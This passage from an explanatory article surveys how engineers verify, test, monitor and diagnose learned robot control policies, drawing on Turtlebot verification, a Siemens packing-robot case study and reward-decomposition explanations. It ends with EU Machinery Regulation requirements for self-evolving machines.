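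Checking several decisions in a row takes much more computation than checking one. To check 12 turns, the verifier has to analyse 12 linked copies of the Turtlebot's network, which together have 384 ReLUs and more than 10^115 possible combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. Single-step queries usually took seconds, two-step queries minutes and 12-step queries hours. About 10 percent of the 4,680 queries reached the 12-hour time limit, all of them 12-step queries.

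### Two policies out of 780

The table shows how many of the 260 policies from each algorithm had a counterexample:

| Mistake | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits an obstacle straight ahead | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Hits an obstacle on the left | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Hits an obstacle on the right | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| Turns right and left forever | 260 | 145 | 214 |
| Circles left forever | 56 | 5 | 26 |
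| Circles right forever | 56 | 120 | 30 |

In total, 752 policies failed at least one collision check, and 778 failed at least one of the six checks. The two that passed all six were trained with PPO. Amir and colleagues also ran policies on a physical robot and confirmed that the ones the verifier had rejected behaved badly.

The success rates cover only the situations that came up in training, while the verifier searches for the worst situation in the range, however rarely the robot encounters it.

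A robot that never drives forward would pass all three collision checks, so Amir and colleagues also compared the two remaining policies on what they call bravery. For each policy, they used the verifier to find the distance to an obstacle straight ahead below which the robot would never drive forward, repeatedly halving the search range. One policy would still drive forward with an obstacle just over 42 centimetres away, while the other never did so when the obstacle was closer than 88 centimetres. The braver policy is the better choice, since it can take shorter routes and still passes the collision checks.

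According to the paper's appendix, the collision queries counted a mistake only if "forward" outscored the other actions by a set margin, which was larger than the gap between the top two scores in 75 percent of sampled decisions. Amir and colleagues used this margin to compare the algorithms fairly, because their scores have different scales. The margin makes the 752 failures more convincing, but a policy could pass and still drive into an obstacle when "forward" scores only slightly higher than the other actions. Before relying on either of the two policies that passed, an engineer should repeat the queries with no margin.

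Amir and colleagues also compared the verifier with gradient attacks, which start from an input and change it step by step to make a mistake more likely. The attacks are much faster, but they found only 1,421 of the 2,126 collision violations. A factory that relied on the attacks could have accepted policies that the verifier would reject.

Policies that had learned not to circle forever sometimes lost this ability after further training. This happened in 21 cases with DDQN, 10 with Reinforce and one with PPO, so engineers have to check each new version again.

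### How much of the range is unsafe

A verifier returns the same result for a policy that breaks a rule on a single input as for one that breaks it on almost every input. Measuring the share of inputs on which each policy breaks the rule distinguishes the two policies.

If the limit in the small example were 0.04 instead of 0.1, the network would fail, because v is 0.05 at both ends of the range. v exceeds 0.04 when x is below 0.01 or above 0.19, which together are 10 percent of the range. Another network might fail on 0.1 percent or 80 percent. An engineer with 752 failing policies could use this share to decide which ones are worth repairing.

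The measurement takes more work than finding one counterexample because the verifier has to keep splitting the input space until each piece is entirely safe, entirely unsafe or too small to matter. Random sampling takes less computation but can miss a thin unsafe region.

The share also differs from the probability of an accident. If the robot in the example spent most of its time 19.5 centimetres from an obstacle, it would break the 0.04 limit most of the time, even though 90 percent of the range is safe. Conversely, a counterexample for the Turtlebot may be a combination of distances that occurs in hardly any real room. Amir and colleagues allowed every combination because the robot has no map and could encounter any arrangement of obstacles.

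A verifier can also measure how far a policy is from meeting its specification. Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, search for the strictest version of a rule that the verifier can prove. For example, if the output must stay above 0, the verifier may prove that an early policy stays above −5 and a later one above −2. Their system, Reintrainer, uses the gap between the proven and required bounds to set penalties for the next round of training, and repeats the cycle until the verifier has proved every rule. They report higher reward and better compliance than an earlier method on six standard control tasks.

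### From one decision to a whole journey

The small network provably keeps to its speed limit of 0.1 metres per second. To see whether the robot avoids the obstacle, we also have to consider how its distance from the obstacle changes as it moves.

If the robot starts 20 centimetres from the obstacle, it approaches at 5 centimetres per second, slows down and settles 15 centimetres away. If it starts 4 centimetres away, it creeps forward, speeds up and hits the obstacle after about 1.6 seconds, without ever breaking the speed limit. The proof is correct, but the specification didn't rule out collisions. A better rule would forbid any forward movement within 5 centimetres of the obstacle, and the verifier would immediately find a counterexample.

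The Turtlebot's collision checks have a similar limitation, because each covers a single decision and a given set of readings. Neighbouring beams are about 10 centimetres apart at a distance of 20 centimetres, so a thin chair leg could stand between them without affecting any reading. The policy cannot avoid an obstacle that is missing from its readings, and no check of the network would reveal this problem.

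To check a sequence of decisions, the verifier also needs a rule for how one set of readings leads to the next. Amir and colleagues relied on the fact that the robot turns by 30 degrees, which is also the angle between its beams. After a turn, each reading moves to the neighbouring beam, and only one of the seven is new. Driving forward has no such simple rule, because the new distances depend on the shape of the room, so the loop checks cover only turning on the spot. A policy that passes them could still drive around the same table forever without reaching its target.

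If engineers can model the surroundings, they can compute a reachable set for the robot after each step, much as the Munich filter does for a person. In their survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) find that these calculations have mostly succeeded on small simulated systems, such as quadrotors and simplified cars. The calculations require an accurate model, and their approximation errors grow with every step.

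Engineers can avoid following every step by finding a *barrier function*, a formula that is negative in the safe region and that no permitted movement can push above zero. A robot that starts in the safe region then stays there. Researchers often train a neural network to serve as the formula, but Manganaris and colleagues point out that a trained network is not guaranteed to have the required property. A verifier then has to check that network as well.

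### Writing rules into the training

Amir, Corsi and others from the same group also tried to train policies that would be more likely to pass. Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming*, had noticed that Turtlebots with high success rates still wasted time and energy. They wrote three short programs, called scenarios, each of which describes one kind of unwanted behaviour:

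- After a turn, the robot must not turn back the other way until it has moved forward.
- The robot must not turn more than 180 degrees in one direction, because turning the other way would be shorter.
- The robot must not turn if the target is straight ahead and the path is clear.

A scenario tracks the robot's actions and marks some of them as blocked. When the policy chooses a blocked action during training, the software adds 1 to the cost for that rule. The learner tries to keep each cost below a limit with Lagrange multipliers, the same kind of adjustable penalty as in Safety Gym.

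The standard version of this method reduced violations but never reached a high success rate. Corsi and colleagues therefore always kept at least half of the total weight on the reward, and started the penalties only after the robot had succeeded in more than 60 percent of its last 100 attempts.

With ordinary PPO, the robot broke the three rules about 13, 3 and 17 times per attempt. With the scenarios, violations almost disappeared and performance did not measurably drop. The robot succeeded about 95 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for ordinary PPO. It is less clear that the rules improved performance, because the paper also mentions policies without scenarios that succeeded about 95 percent of the time.

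Corsi and colleagues then ran a verifier on 60 policies of each kind, all with success rates of at least 85 percent:

| Rule | Ordinary PPO | With scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| No turning back | 60 violated | 22 violated, 38 proved |
| No turn over 180 degrees | 51 violated, 9 undecided | 41 proved, 19 undecided |
| No turning when the path is clear | 60 violated | 9 violated, 34 proved, 17 undecided |

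The scenarios clearly increased compliance. The robots almost never broke the first rule in simulation, but the verifier found that 22 of the 60 policies could break it. Low violation counts in training are therefore weak evidence that a policy will always follow a rule.

None of the three rules is about collisions, so these results mainly show that the robot became more efficient and predictable. Someone also has to write the rules, and Corsi and colleagues tested no more than three at once. Even with a limit of 36 hours per query, the verifier left many cases undecided. The networks had 32 neurons per layer, twice as many as in the earlier study.

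### Estimating the risk of a whole mission

Some questions are about probabilities over hours of work, such as how likely an underwater robot is to finish a job without damaging anything. *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2023) studies a simulated robot that inspects six mooring chains at a floating wind farm and cleans off marine growth with a water jet. The robot has to clean as many chains as possible while keeping its probability of catastrophic damage at or below 5 percent and its expected energy use within the energy it has left.

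Zhao and colleagues describe the mission as a Markov model, a diagram of stages such as inspecting, cleaning and travelling. Each possible move between stages has a rate, which is how often it happens per unit of time. Software uses these rates to calculate the probability of damage and the expected energy use for each plan.

The true rates are unknown, so the robot updates its estimates as it works. For common events, such as a failed attempt at cleaning, the new estimate is

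λ = (t₀λ₀ + n) / (t₀ + t)

Here λ₀ is the rate experts expected, n is the number of events in t minutes of observation, and t₀ is how many minutes of observation the experts' estimate is worth. Suppose they expected 0.02 failures per minute and the robot then has two failures in 20 minutes. The new rate is 0.073 per minute if the experts' estimate is worth 10 minutes and 0.060 if it is worth 20. Zhao and colleagues keep the whole range between such values instead of choosing one, so the predictions for the mission are ranges too.

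The rate of catastrophic damage needs a different calculation, because the robot should never experience any. Experts state only how confident they are that the rate lies within certain limits. The software combines this with the time the robot has worked without such damage and finds the lowest and highest estimates of the rate that are consistent with both.

In one simulated mission, the robot had eight possible plans when it reached the third chain, and all met the conditions. Seven remained after one failed cleaning attempt, and five after a second. The third attempt succeeded. Each failure used energy and lowered the robot's estimate of its own reliability.

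Unlike the Turtlebot checks, this approach covers risks over a whole mission. But it analyses a hand-written model of the mission, not a neural network. If a particular sensor reading made a learned policy steer into a chain, the model could reflect this only as a higher rate of damage. The model also assumes that the chance of moving to the next stage doesn't depend on how the robot reached the current one, which would be wrong if a nozzle wore out with use. And a limit of 5 percent still allows an average of one robot to be lost in every 20 missions.

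A verifier could rule out specific bad decisions by the policy, and a mission model could then estimate the remaining risks, such as currents and poor visibility.

### Cameras and very large policies

Small controllers that receive a few measurements, like the Turtlebot's, are the easiest to verify. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) describes verifying such networks as relatively straightforward, but few studies deal directly with camera images. An image has thousands of inputs, and deciding which images belong in the input range is difficult. Letting every pixel vary freely fills most of the range with noise that no camera would record, but allowing only slight changes to each pixel of a recorded image leaves out the same scene at dusk.

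Researchers can replace the camera with a second network that generates the image for each position of the robot, and verify it together with the robot's own network. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, did this for emergency braking. Their generator varies the images using physical quantities such as lighting, where earlier ones used random numbers with no physical meaning, so engineers can say which conditions a proof covers.

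Their software divides the possible starting states into cells. For each cell, it first simulates many runs and marks the whole cell unsafe if any run fails. If none fails, it tries to prove the cell safe, using methods that need more computation when the simple ones are inconclusive. With greyscale images and an older image generator, it classified every cell as safe or unsafe, while the best previous tool had left 38 percent undecided. With colour images and the new generator, it classified more than 80 percent. That figure includes cells found to be unsafe, so it does not mean the system brakes safely from 80 percent of starting states.

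These guarantees apply to a real vehicle only to the extent that the artificial images resemble real ones. For example, if the generator never produces images of reflections on a wet road, the proof does not cover them.

Networks can also be too large to check by proof. The problems in the 2026 competition include an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but that does not mean any tool solved it. Such a problem may also cover only small changes to a single picture, far less than everything a robot could see.

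Manganaris and colleagues write that many verification tools still work only on networks with a simple layered structure and limited depth. The most capable robots increasingly use transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, or diffusion models, which build an action gradually from random noise. Researchers have started work on verifying these networks, but current tools often cannot analyse them. Diffusion adds a problem similar to the Turtlebot's 12-step loops. If a policy needs ten passes through its network to produce one action, the verifier has to follow all ten to check that single action.

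The verifier can also make mistakes. In the competition, Ladner and colleagues deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists is much harder to check. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while real computers round their results, so a policy very close to its limit may pass in the proof but fail on the robot, or give different results on two computers.

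When a policy can't be checked by proof, engineers can use a filter outside the network, like the one on the Munich arm, or a monitor that stops the robot when something seems wrong. Manganaris and colleagues report that monitors already work on real robots with one and two arms. Some check for situations unlike those in the training data, and others use a vision-language model to detect when the robot is failing. These monitors scale much better than proofs but offer weaker guarantees.

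## Finding out why a factory robot fails

At a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany, a two-armed robot packed accessory bags into cardboard boxes and often left part of a bag's contents on top of the product. In *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task*, Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) sorted the robot's failures by type and looked for their causes.

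This robot learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues started with π0.5, a large pre-trained policy that turns camera images and instructions into movements, and fine-tuned it on recordings of people controlling the robot remotely. Training used no reward, so a faulty reward could not have caused the failures. The case therefore shows how hard diagnosis is even without the complications of reinforcement learning.

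### A bag that has to lie flat

Each transparent bag holds a manual and a connector cable. One arm lifts a bag from a pile and puts it into the free space beside the product. The other arm pushes in anything that sticks out and presses the bag down. Nothing may rise above the product, because the box has to close flat.

Zhu and colleagues first practised on a laboratory copy of the workcell, making about 900 recordings. People naturally shake such a bag to settle its contents, and curl it to make it fit. Operators found both movements hard to perform consistently by remote control. Repeated shaking is also hard for the policy to learn, because it has no memory. Zhu and colleagues dropped both movements and let gravity settle the contents as the arm lifted the bag. After that, they collected data much faster and with fewer errors.

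They then had about two weeks in the factory, where they made 2,535 recordings, or roughly 10 hours of data:

| Stage | Recordings | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 693 | Few bags, contents settled to one side, every bag easy to grasp |
| Round 2 | 199 | Robot had to move some bags before grasping them |
| Round 3 | 1,401 | Full piles of jumbled bags, as in production |
| Between rounds | 242 | Recovery from failed grasps, double picks and poor placement |

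After each round, they retrained the policy on all the data collected so far. The policy had to succeed in at least 70 percent of test attempts before they moved on.

Adding difficulties gradually also makes failures easier to diagnose. If a robot succeeds in round 1 but fails in round 2, the new condition is probably the cause. Round 3 was less useful for diagnosis because it removed two simplifications at once.

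### From types of failure to causes

In the final tests, the robot had to empty a bin of 30 bags, with one minute for each attempt. Zhu and colleagues wrote a short description of every failure in two trials under production conditions:

| Failure | Share of failed attempts | Likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Contents left on top of the product | 65% | Small parts hidden under the manual, or a cable hook caught on it |
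| Several bags picked up | 23% | Edges of transparent bags hard to distinguish |
| Bag not fully inserted | 15% | Wrist camera's view blocked, or a poor grasp earlier |
| Poor or failed grasp | 15% | Gripper not deep enough, at a bad angle, or closed on the contents |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some attempts contained several errors. Zhu and colleagues don't give a final success rate, but they write that it "did not meet expectations". The percentages would fit 13 failures in each trial, which would mean the robot packed a little over half of the bags.

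The causes lie in different parts of the system, and each calls for a different repair.

Zhu and colleagues found that many failures began with a poor camera view. If a manual hides a cable from every camera, more demonstrations will not help much. They suggest using the second arm's wrist camera for another view.

Delays in the remote control made operators overcorrect, and the policy learned from these clumsy movements in its training data. Zhu and colleagues made the remote control more responsive and had the robot compute its next movements while still carrying out the current ones. They describe the second change as critical for smooth and accurate motion.

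**Data.** They reviewed every recording and removed the faulty ones, less than 5 percent of the total. The recovery recordings had a less visible weakness, because operators had steered the robot into trouble on purpose and the policy may get into different kinds of trouble by itself. Zhu and colleagues recommend letting the policy run and having an operator take over when it fails, as Luo and colleagues did with the memory card.

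A simple success rate gives the same score to a robot that never grasps the bag and one that leaves a cable end sticking up, so Zhu and colleagues want to score each part of the task separately. The test itself can also be at fault, as in the Neuromeka trial, where software marked two cable insertions as complete too early.

Most of these remedies are still proposals. Zhu and colleagues report faster data collection and smoother movement, but they don't compare failure rates before and after any single change. Their explanations of the failures are informed judgements by people who watched the robot. To confirm that the camera view causes double picks, for example, they would need to change only the view and repeat the trial.

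### What reinforcement learning adds

When an imitation policy fails, an engineer can compare its movements with the demonstrations. A policy that learned by trial and error may have found a movement that nobody demonstrated, so there is nothing to compare it with.

The reward may also arrive long after the mistake. Suppose the packing robot earned 1 for a box that closes and 0 otherwise. If it grasped a bag badly at step 20 and the box failed to close at step 140, an engineer could not tell from the final zero which of the 140 actions caused the failure. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes EDGE, a method that learns which time steps contributed to the final reward.

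The reward itself may also be wrong, and more training on the same reward would not fix that. *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment* (Bharadhwaj, 2021) gives the example of a robot that learns to bring someone a cup of water but drops it instead of handing it over.

Finally, every update changes the policy, so the version that caused a failure may no longer exist by the time engineers investigate it. The new version may have lost the fault by chance or acquired another one, as the Turtlebots did when they started circling again after more training.

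### Searching for failures before use

Researchers can study rare failures by looking for them in simulation. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022) present STARLA in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. STARLA searches for episodes that end in an unsafe state. They call these functional faults and distinguish them from reward faults, in which the policy earns too little reward. A driverless car that ignores a stop sign has a functional fault even if it earns more reward by arriving early.

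STARLA works with policies that calculate a Q-value for each action, which is the total future reward they expect from it. It divides each Q-value by a chosen number d and rounds up. States with the same results for every action belong to the same *abstract state*. For example, with d = 1:

| State | Q-value, left | Q-value, right | Abstract state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.3 | 14.8 | (13, 15) |
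| B | 12.9 | 14.1 | (13, 15) |
| C | 12.3 | 9.6 | (13, 10) |

States A and B count as the same because, under the policy, each action has almost the same value in A as in B. Grouping states this way reduced about 250,000 states to 1,035 on one test problem.

The search then has six steps:

1. Run the policy from random starting points, and label each episode as faulty or safe.
2. Train a random forest, a group of decision trees whose predictions are averaged, to predict faults from the abstract states that occur in an episode. Episodes from the policy's own training provide extra examples.
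3. Select promising episodes. These have a low reward, a high predicted chance of a fault, or many decisions in which the policy barely preferred its chosen action.
4. Create new episodes by joining the start of one to the end of another at a shared abstract state. Occasionally change a state slightly and run the policy from there.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for up to ten generations. Then run the best candidates in the simulator and discard any that the policy would not produce.
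6. Train a single decision tree on the confirmed failures and some safe episodes, to obtain rules that people can read.

Zolfagharian and colleagues tested STARLA on two standard simulated problems. In Cart-Pole, a cart has to balance a pole without leaving its track. In Mountain Car, a weak car has to build up enough speed to climb a hill without crossing the border on the other side. They compared STARLA with random testing over the same number of episodes:

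| Problem | Episodes | Faults found at random | Faults found by STARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 5,441 | 1,789 | 2,367 |
| Mountain Car | 2,948 | 390 | 466 |

These totals exclude the 1,500 random episodes that STARLA needed to start. Including them reduces its advantage from 32 to 25 percent on Cart-Pole and from 19 to 11 percent on Mountain Car.

The rules may be more useful than the extra failures. One Cart-Pole rule predicts a fault if abstract states 12 and 23 occur and state 5 does not. Zolfagharian and colleagues looked up the recorded positions for these states. In states 12 and 23, the cart is near the right end of the track and the pole leans sharply to the right, so the cart has to move right to catch the pole and leaves the track. In state 5, the pole is steadier and the cart still has room to recover. With this information, an engineer could reward the cart for staying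 near the middle.

The rules were about 99 percent accurate on Cart-Pole data with equal numbers of faulty and safe episodes. At that accuracy, a rule wrongly flags a little over 1 percent of safe episodes. If a robot fails only once in 1,000 attempts, that would mean about 13 false alarms for every real failure. The rules also ignore the order of events, and they identify what tends to accompany failures, which is not always what causes them.

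Failures were also unusually easy to find in these tests, since about a third of the Cart-Pole episodes in random testing contained one. Zolfagharian and colleagues expect real systems to have far fewer. A robot that rarely fails might provide too few examples of failure to train the random forest.

### Predicting a failure while the robot works

The same group uses abstract states to raise an alarm during operation. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *SMARLA*, describe a monitor that keeps a list of the abstract states that have occurred so far in an episode. At each step:

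1. It adds the current abstract state to the list.
2. Every tree in a random forest estimates the probability of a safety violation.
3. The monitor calculates the average estimate p and a 95 percent confidence interval, p ± 1.96σ/√m, where σ is the spread of the estimates and m is the number of trees.
4. It raises an alarm if the upper end of the interval reaches 50 percent.

Suppose 100 trees give an average of 46 percent with a spread of 30 percentage points. The interval runs from about 40 to 52 percent, so the monitor raises an alarm because the upper end is above the threshold, even though the average is below it. Using the upper end instead of the average gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. The interval only measures how much the trees' estimates differ, so a narrow interval can still be wrong.

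Zolfagharian and colleagues tested the monitor on 1,000 simulated episodes of each of three problems:

| Problem | Violations predicted | False alarms | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 99 of 99 | 11 | 105 steps |
| Mountain Car | 132 of 132 | 2 | 74 steps |
| Highway driving | 40 of 59 | 46 | 3 steps |

The highway problem is the most relevant to a shared workspace, because other vehicles move around the learner. The monitor missed almost a third of the collisions in this problem, and more than half of its alarms were false. Some warnings came only one step before the collision.

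SMARLA uses everything that has happened in the episode, unlike the safety critics described earlier, which evaluate an action from the current situation. An alarm does not explain the failure, but it gives engineers a place in the recording to start looking.

Zolfagharian (2024) combines the two methods in *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring*, arguing that no test before deployment can cover every situation. Neither paper includes a test on a physical robot. Both methods also assume that the policy chooses from a short list of actions, but most robot arms receive continuous commands.

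These two methods can miss dangers too, because they rely on the policy's own Q-values. If a policy ignores a worker standing beside the robot, its Q-values will be the same with or without the worker. Both methods then group the two situations into the same abstract state, which hides the fact that one is more dangerous.

### Which part of the reward drove the action

Many rewards are sums of several terms, such as points for speed and penalties for energy use. A policy normally learns only from the total. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, keep the terms separate, so that engineers can see what the policy expected to gain and lose from an action:

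1. Divide the reward into types that people understand.
2. Learn a separate Q-value for each type. Their sum is the ordinary Q-value, and the robot still takes the action with the highest sum.
3. To explain why the robot preferred action a to action b in state s, subtract the values type by type: Δ_c = Q_c(s, a) − Q_c(s, b).
4. Find the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Juozapaitis and colleagues call this part of a *minimal sufficient explanation*.

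Suppose a mobile robot in a warehouse can drive straight past a worker or take a detour. With invented values:

| Reward type | Pass close | Detour | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 9.0 | 4.0 | +5.0 |
| Distance from the worker | −4.0 | −1.0 | −3.0 |
| Energy | −1.0 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| Smoothness | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Total | 3.5 | 1.3 | +2.2 |

The robot passes close to the worker because 3.5 is more than 1.3. The advantage in speed alone outweighs the disadvantages, which add up to 3.3, so the short explanation is that the robot gains 5.0 for speed and loses only 3.0 for distance. The distance value of −4.0 for passing close also shows that the policy predicts a penalty near the worker. If both distance values had been zero, an engineer would have checked the sensors or the training data before changing the reward.

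The explanation is accurate only if the separate Q-values are. An earlier method, HRA, learns each one as if the robot would go on to pursue only that type of reward. In a small grid world, this led a learner to walk into a wall beside a treasure chest. It had learned its gold values as if it would go on to collect gold, and its treasure values as if it would open the chest, but it could not do both. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead update the Q-values for every reward type using the action that is best overall. They prove that the values then converge to the correct ones for problems small enough to store in a table, but they have only experimental evidence for neural networks.

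They used the method to find several faults in a simulated lunar lander:

- Near the landing site, the policy's choices depended almost entirely on *shaping rewards*, extra points that designers add to guide learning. The penalty for crashing hardly mattered.
- A policy trained with HRA let the lander crash because this avoided further penalties for fuel, speed and instability.
- Some Q-values for penalties were large and positive, which should be impossible. The cause was a small error from the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network, which grew during training.

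The first policy landed safely, so its success rate would not have revealed the problem.

Iucci (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Risk Mitigation in Human-Robot Collaboration Scenarios*, applied reward decomposition to a simulated warehouse robot that works near people. An earlier version of the robot wasted time by repeatedly slowing down. Iucci changed the learning algorithm and found that the new robot used its actions more evenly. The explanations also revealed weaknesses in its policy. More varied actions are not necessarily safer, and Iucci did not test a real robot.

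### Do explanations help people find faults?

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested this with 124 people who had not studied AI (*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, 2019). The participants watched a trained agent play a simple strategy game. Some saw bars showing the separate Q-values, some saw maps of the features that most affected those values, some both, and some neither.

Participants who saw the bars gave significantly better descriptions of how the player made decisions. The player had a real fault in that it predicted heavy penalties for attacking its own side even when it was attacking an enemy, because its learning algorithm had calculated the values as if the player would keep making random moves. Only eight participants noticed this, and all of them were among those who saw the bars, about one in eight of that group.

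More information sometimes made participants' predictions worse. At three of the 14 decision points, those with both explanations were the worst at predicting the player's next action, and those with neither were the best. Some participants complained that the display was confusing.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) compared reward decomposition with short summaries of a policy's behaviour in decisive situations. Reward decomposition generally helped people more in identifying the policy's priorities, but the summaries gave some additional help when those priorities differed only slightly.

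These studies suggest that reward decomposition can help people notice a fault, but neither tested whether factory operators can find and repair one. Operators also have less time than participants in the first study, who had at least eight minutes for each decision. The 2022 survey concludes that reward-based explanations need further steps before people can act on them.

### Repairing one failure without causing another

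In the warehouse example, doubling the weight of the distance term changes the difference between the two routes to

5.0 − 6.0 + 0.5 − 0.3 = −0.8

so the robot would now take the detour. But the new weight applies everywhere. Suppose that in a narrow aisle with no detour, the robot can edge past a worker or wait. Edging past used to earn 3 for speed and lose 2 for distance, against 0 for waiting. With the doubled weight it loses 4, so the robot waits for as long as the worker stays there. The repair has replaced a dangerous failure with a robot that blocks the aisle.

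Retraining would also change the Q-values, so this arithmetic is only useful for choosing what to test. If the robot must never come within a certain distance of a person, the right repair is a safety filter that enforces that limit, not a new weight.

Software engineers guard against such side effects with *regression tests*, which repeat old tests after every change. For a robot, engineers can save the starting conditions of each failure and run every new version from them, along with a sample of situations the old version handled well. Zhu and colleagues partly guarded against side effects by retraining on all their data after each round, which makes the policy less likely to forget earlier skills. Their 70 percent threshold is a weaker protection, because the overall success rate can rise even if one type of failure becomes more common.

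Engineers also need enough repetitions to show that a failure has become less frequent. If the Siemens percentages mean six double picks in about 60 attempts, the double-pick rate was roughly 10 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is now lower, the robot would need 29 attempts in a row without a double pick, by the same calculation as for the factory success rates.

Bharadhwaj proposes that people check short stretches of a robot's behaviour and mark each as acceptable or not. During training, they would switch to a different reward when they saw something unacceptable. The finished robot would come with a sheet that lists the share of acceptable stretches for each task, so people could see if its behaviour on one task got worse. Bharadhwaj has not tested the idea, and he acknowledges that nobody can watch a robot train for days and that changing the reward may cause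 the policy to forget what it has learned.

### The records that diagnosis requires

Engineers can use these methods only if the robot's software saved the right information before and during the failure:

| Record | What engineers can check with it |
|---|---|
| Policy version, training data and reward code | Whether an update introduced the fault |
| Sensor readings and images as the policy received them, with times | Whether the hazard was visible, and whether data arrived late |
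| The action that the policy chose and the one that the robot carried out | Whether the policy, a safety filter or the controller was responsible |
| Q-values for the alternatives, if the policy calculates them | What the policy preferred, and by how much |
| Each part of the reward separately | Whether the reward favoured the wrong behaviour |
| Human interventions and protective stops | Whether somebody prevented or caused the failure |
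| The recorded outcome and the evidence for it | Whether the success test was wrong |
| Calibration, repairs and changes to the workcell | Whether the hardware or surroundings had changed |

Engineers need the same records for successful attempts, because a blocked camera view explains a failure only if the view is usually clearer when the robot succeeds. The law may also require some of these records, but a log that satisfies an inspector may lack the images or Q-values an engineer needs.

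Some of this information cannot be recovered later. A video can show that the robot passed close to a worker, but if the software saved only the total reward, nobody can work out how much of it came from speed and how much from distance.

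## What European law and safety standards ask of machines that learn

From 20 January 2027, companies that sell robots in the European Union must comply with *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It replaces a 2006 directive and adds rules for machines that learn, including rules about the records they must keep.

A factory that builds a robot for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, so the regulation would cover Neuromeka's motor line if it were in Europe. Machinery designed for research and used temporarily in laboratories is exempt, so the air hockey arms probably are too.

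### Limits, records and corrections

The regulation sets three requirements for the control systems of machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that work with some degree of autonomy:

- The machine must not act "beyond its defined task and movement space".
- If software performs a safety function, the system must be able to record data about its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for one year.
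- People must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

Other rules apply to every machine's control system. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in a risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. A log must record interventions and any new versions of the safety software for five years after each upload.

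Limits on a robot's movement space are easier to enforce than limits on its task, because a conventional controller can keep an arm out of a forbidden area whatever action the policy outputs. A packing robot could press on the product instead of the bag without leaving its permitted space. To limit the task, manufacturers will need to describe it in terms that software can check, such as the maximum force or the permitted tools.

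This rule requires much narrower records than engineers need for diagnosis. The records cover only the decisions of safety software, and only so that authorities can check compliance. If a robot running a learned policy keeps dropping parts and no safety function is involved, the rule does not require any record of the policy's decisions.

The regulation does not specify how people should correct a machine. Retraining can take hours and may introduce another fault, so the quickest correction is probably to stop the robot and restore an earlier policy.

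Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must also tell operators, in a way they understand, what it is going to do and why. A light projected onto the table could show where a robot's arm will move next. Explaining the reason for the movement is harder when a neural network controls the arm, and the studies of reward decomposition suggest that extra information can confuse people.

### Which machines are "self-evolving"?

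The regulation does not define the term. Cristal Standards (2025), a trade blog, reports considerable debate about the term and argues that it covers far more than many technologists would assume.

A robot that updates its policy while it works clearly qualifies for outside assessment. A neural network that engineers train before sale and then freeze is harder to classify. The regulation's preamble exempts software from outside assessment if it is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen network can no longer learn, which supports an exemption, but nobody programmed its behaviour line by line, so it may not meet the second condition.

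The preamble's reasons favour the broader reading, because they include dependence on data and opacity, and freezing a network changes neither. If a people detector never saw a crouching worker in training, it is as likely to miss one when frozen as when it is still learning. Until an authority or a court decides, a cautious manufacturer would assume that frozen networks count.

### Who has to check a learned component

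The regulation treats a learned task policy differently from a learned safety function. A safety function carries out a protective measure, and its failure could increase a risk. If a safety function relies on self-evolving machine learning, the assessment must involve a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to check products.

| Component | Who assesses it |
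|---|---|
| Learned policy that inserts cables, with a conventional protective stop | The manufacturer |
| Conventional sensor that detects people | The manufacturer, if harmonised standards cover all relevant requirements and it follows them; otherwise a notified body |
| Self-evolving neural network that detects people and stops the arm | A notified body |

Harmonised standards are European standards that manufacturers can follow to show that they comply with a law. The first row applies only if the machine does not need outside assessment for another reason.

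Manufacturers can choose between three forms of outside assessment. The notified body can examine a sample of the design, approve and monitor the manufacturer's quality system, or check each machine individually. A machine does not need a second outside assessment just because it contains a learned safety component that has already passed as a separate product.

The manufacturer of a cable-inserting robot still has to assess its risks and keep the policy within its limits, but doesn't need anyone else's approval. Neuromeka's neural safety monitor would probably belong in the third row. SEVI's safety critic probably would not, because it protected a motherboard and the regulation defines risk in terms of injury and damage to health. The critic would become a safety function if engineers relied on it to limit the force on a worker's hand.

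### The AI Act after the 2026 Omnibus

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems on risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy, among other things. Under the Act, an AI system inside a product is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product requires a third-party assessment. A neural network that detects people near a robot could therefore have fallen under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation.

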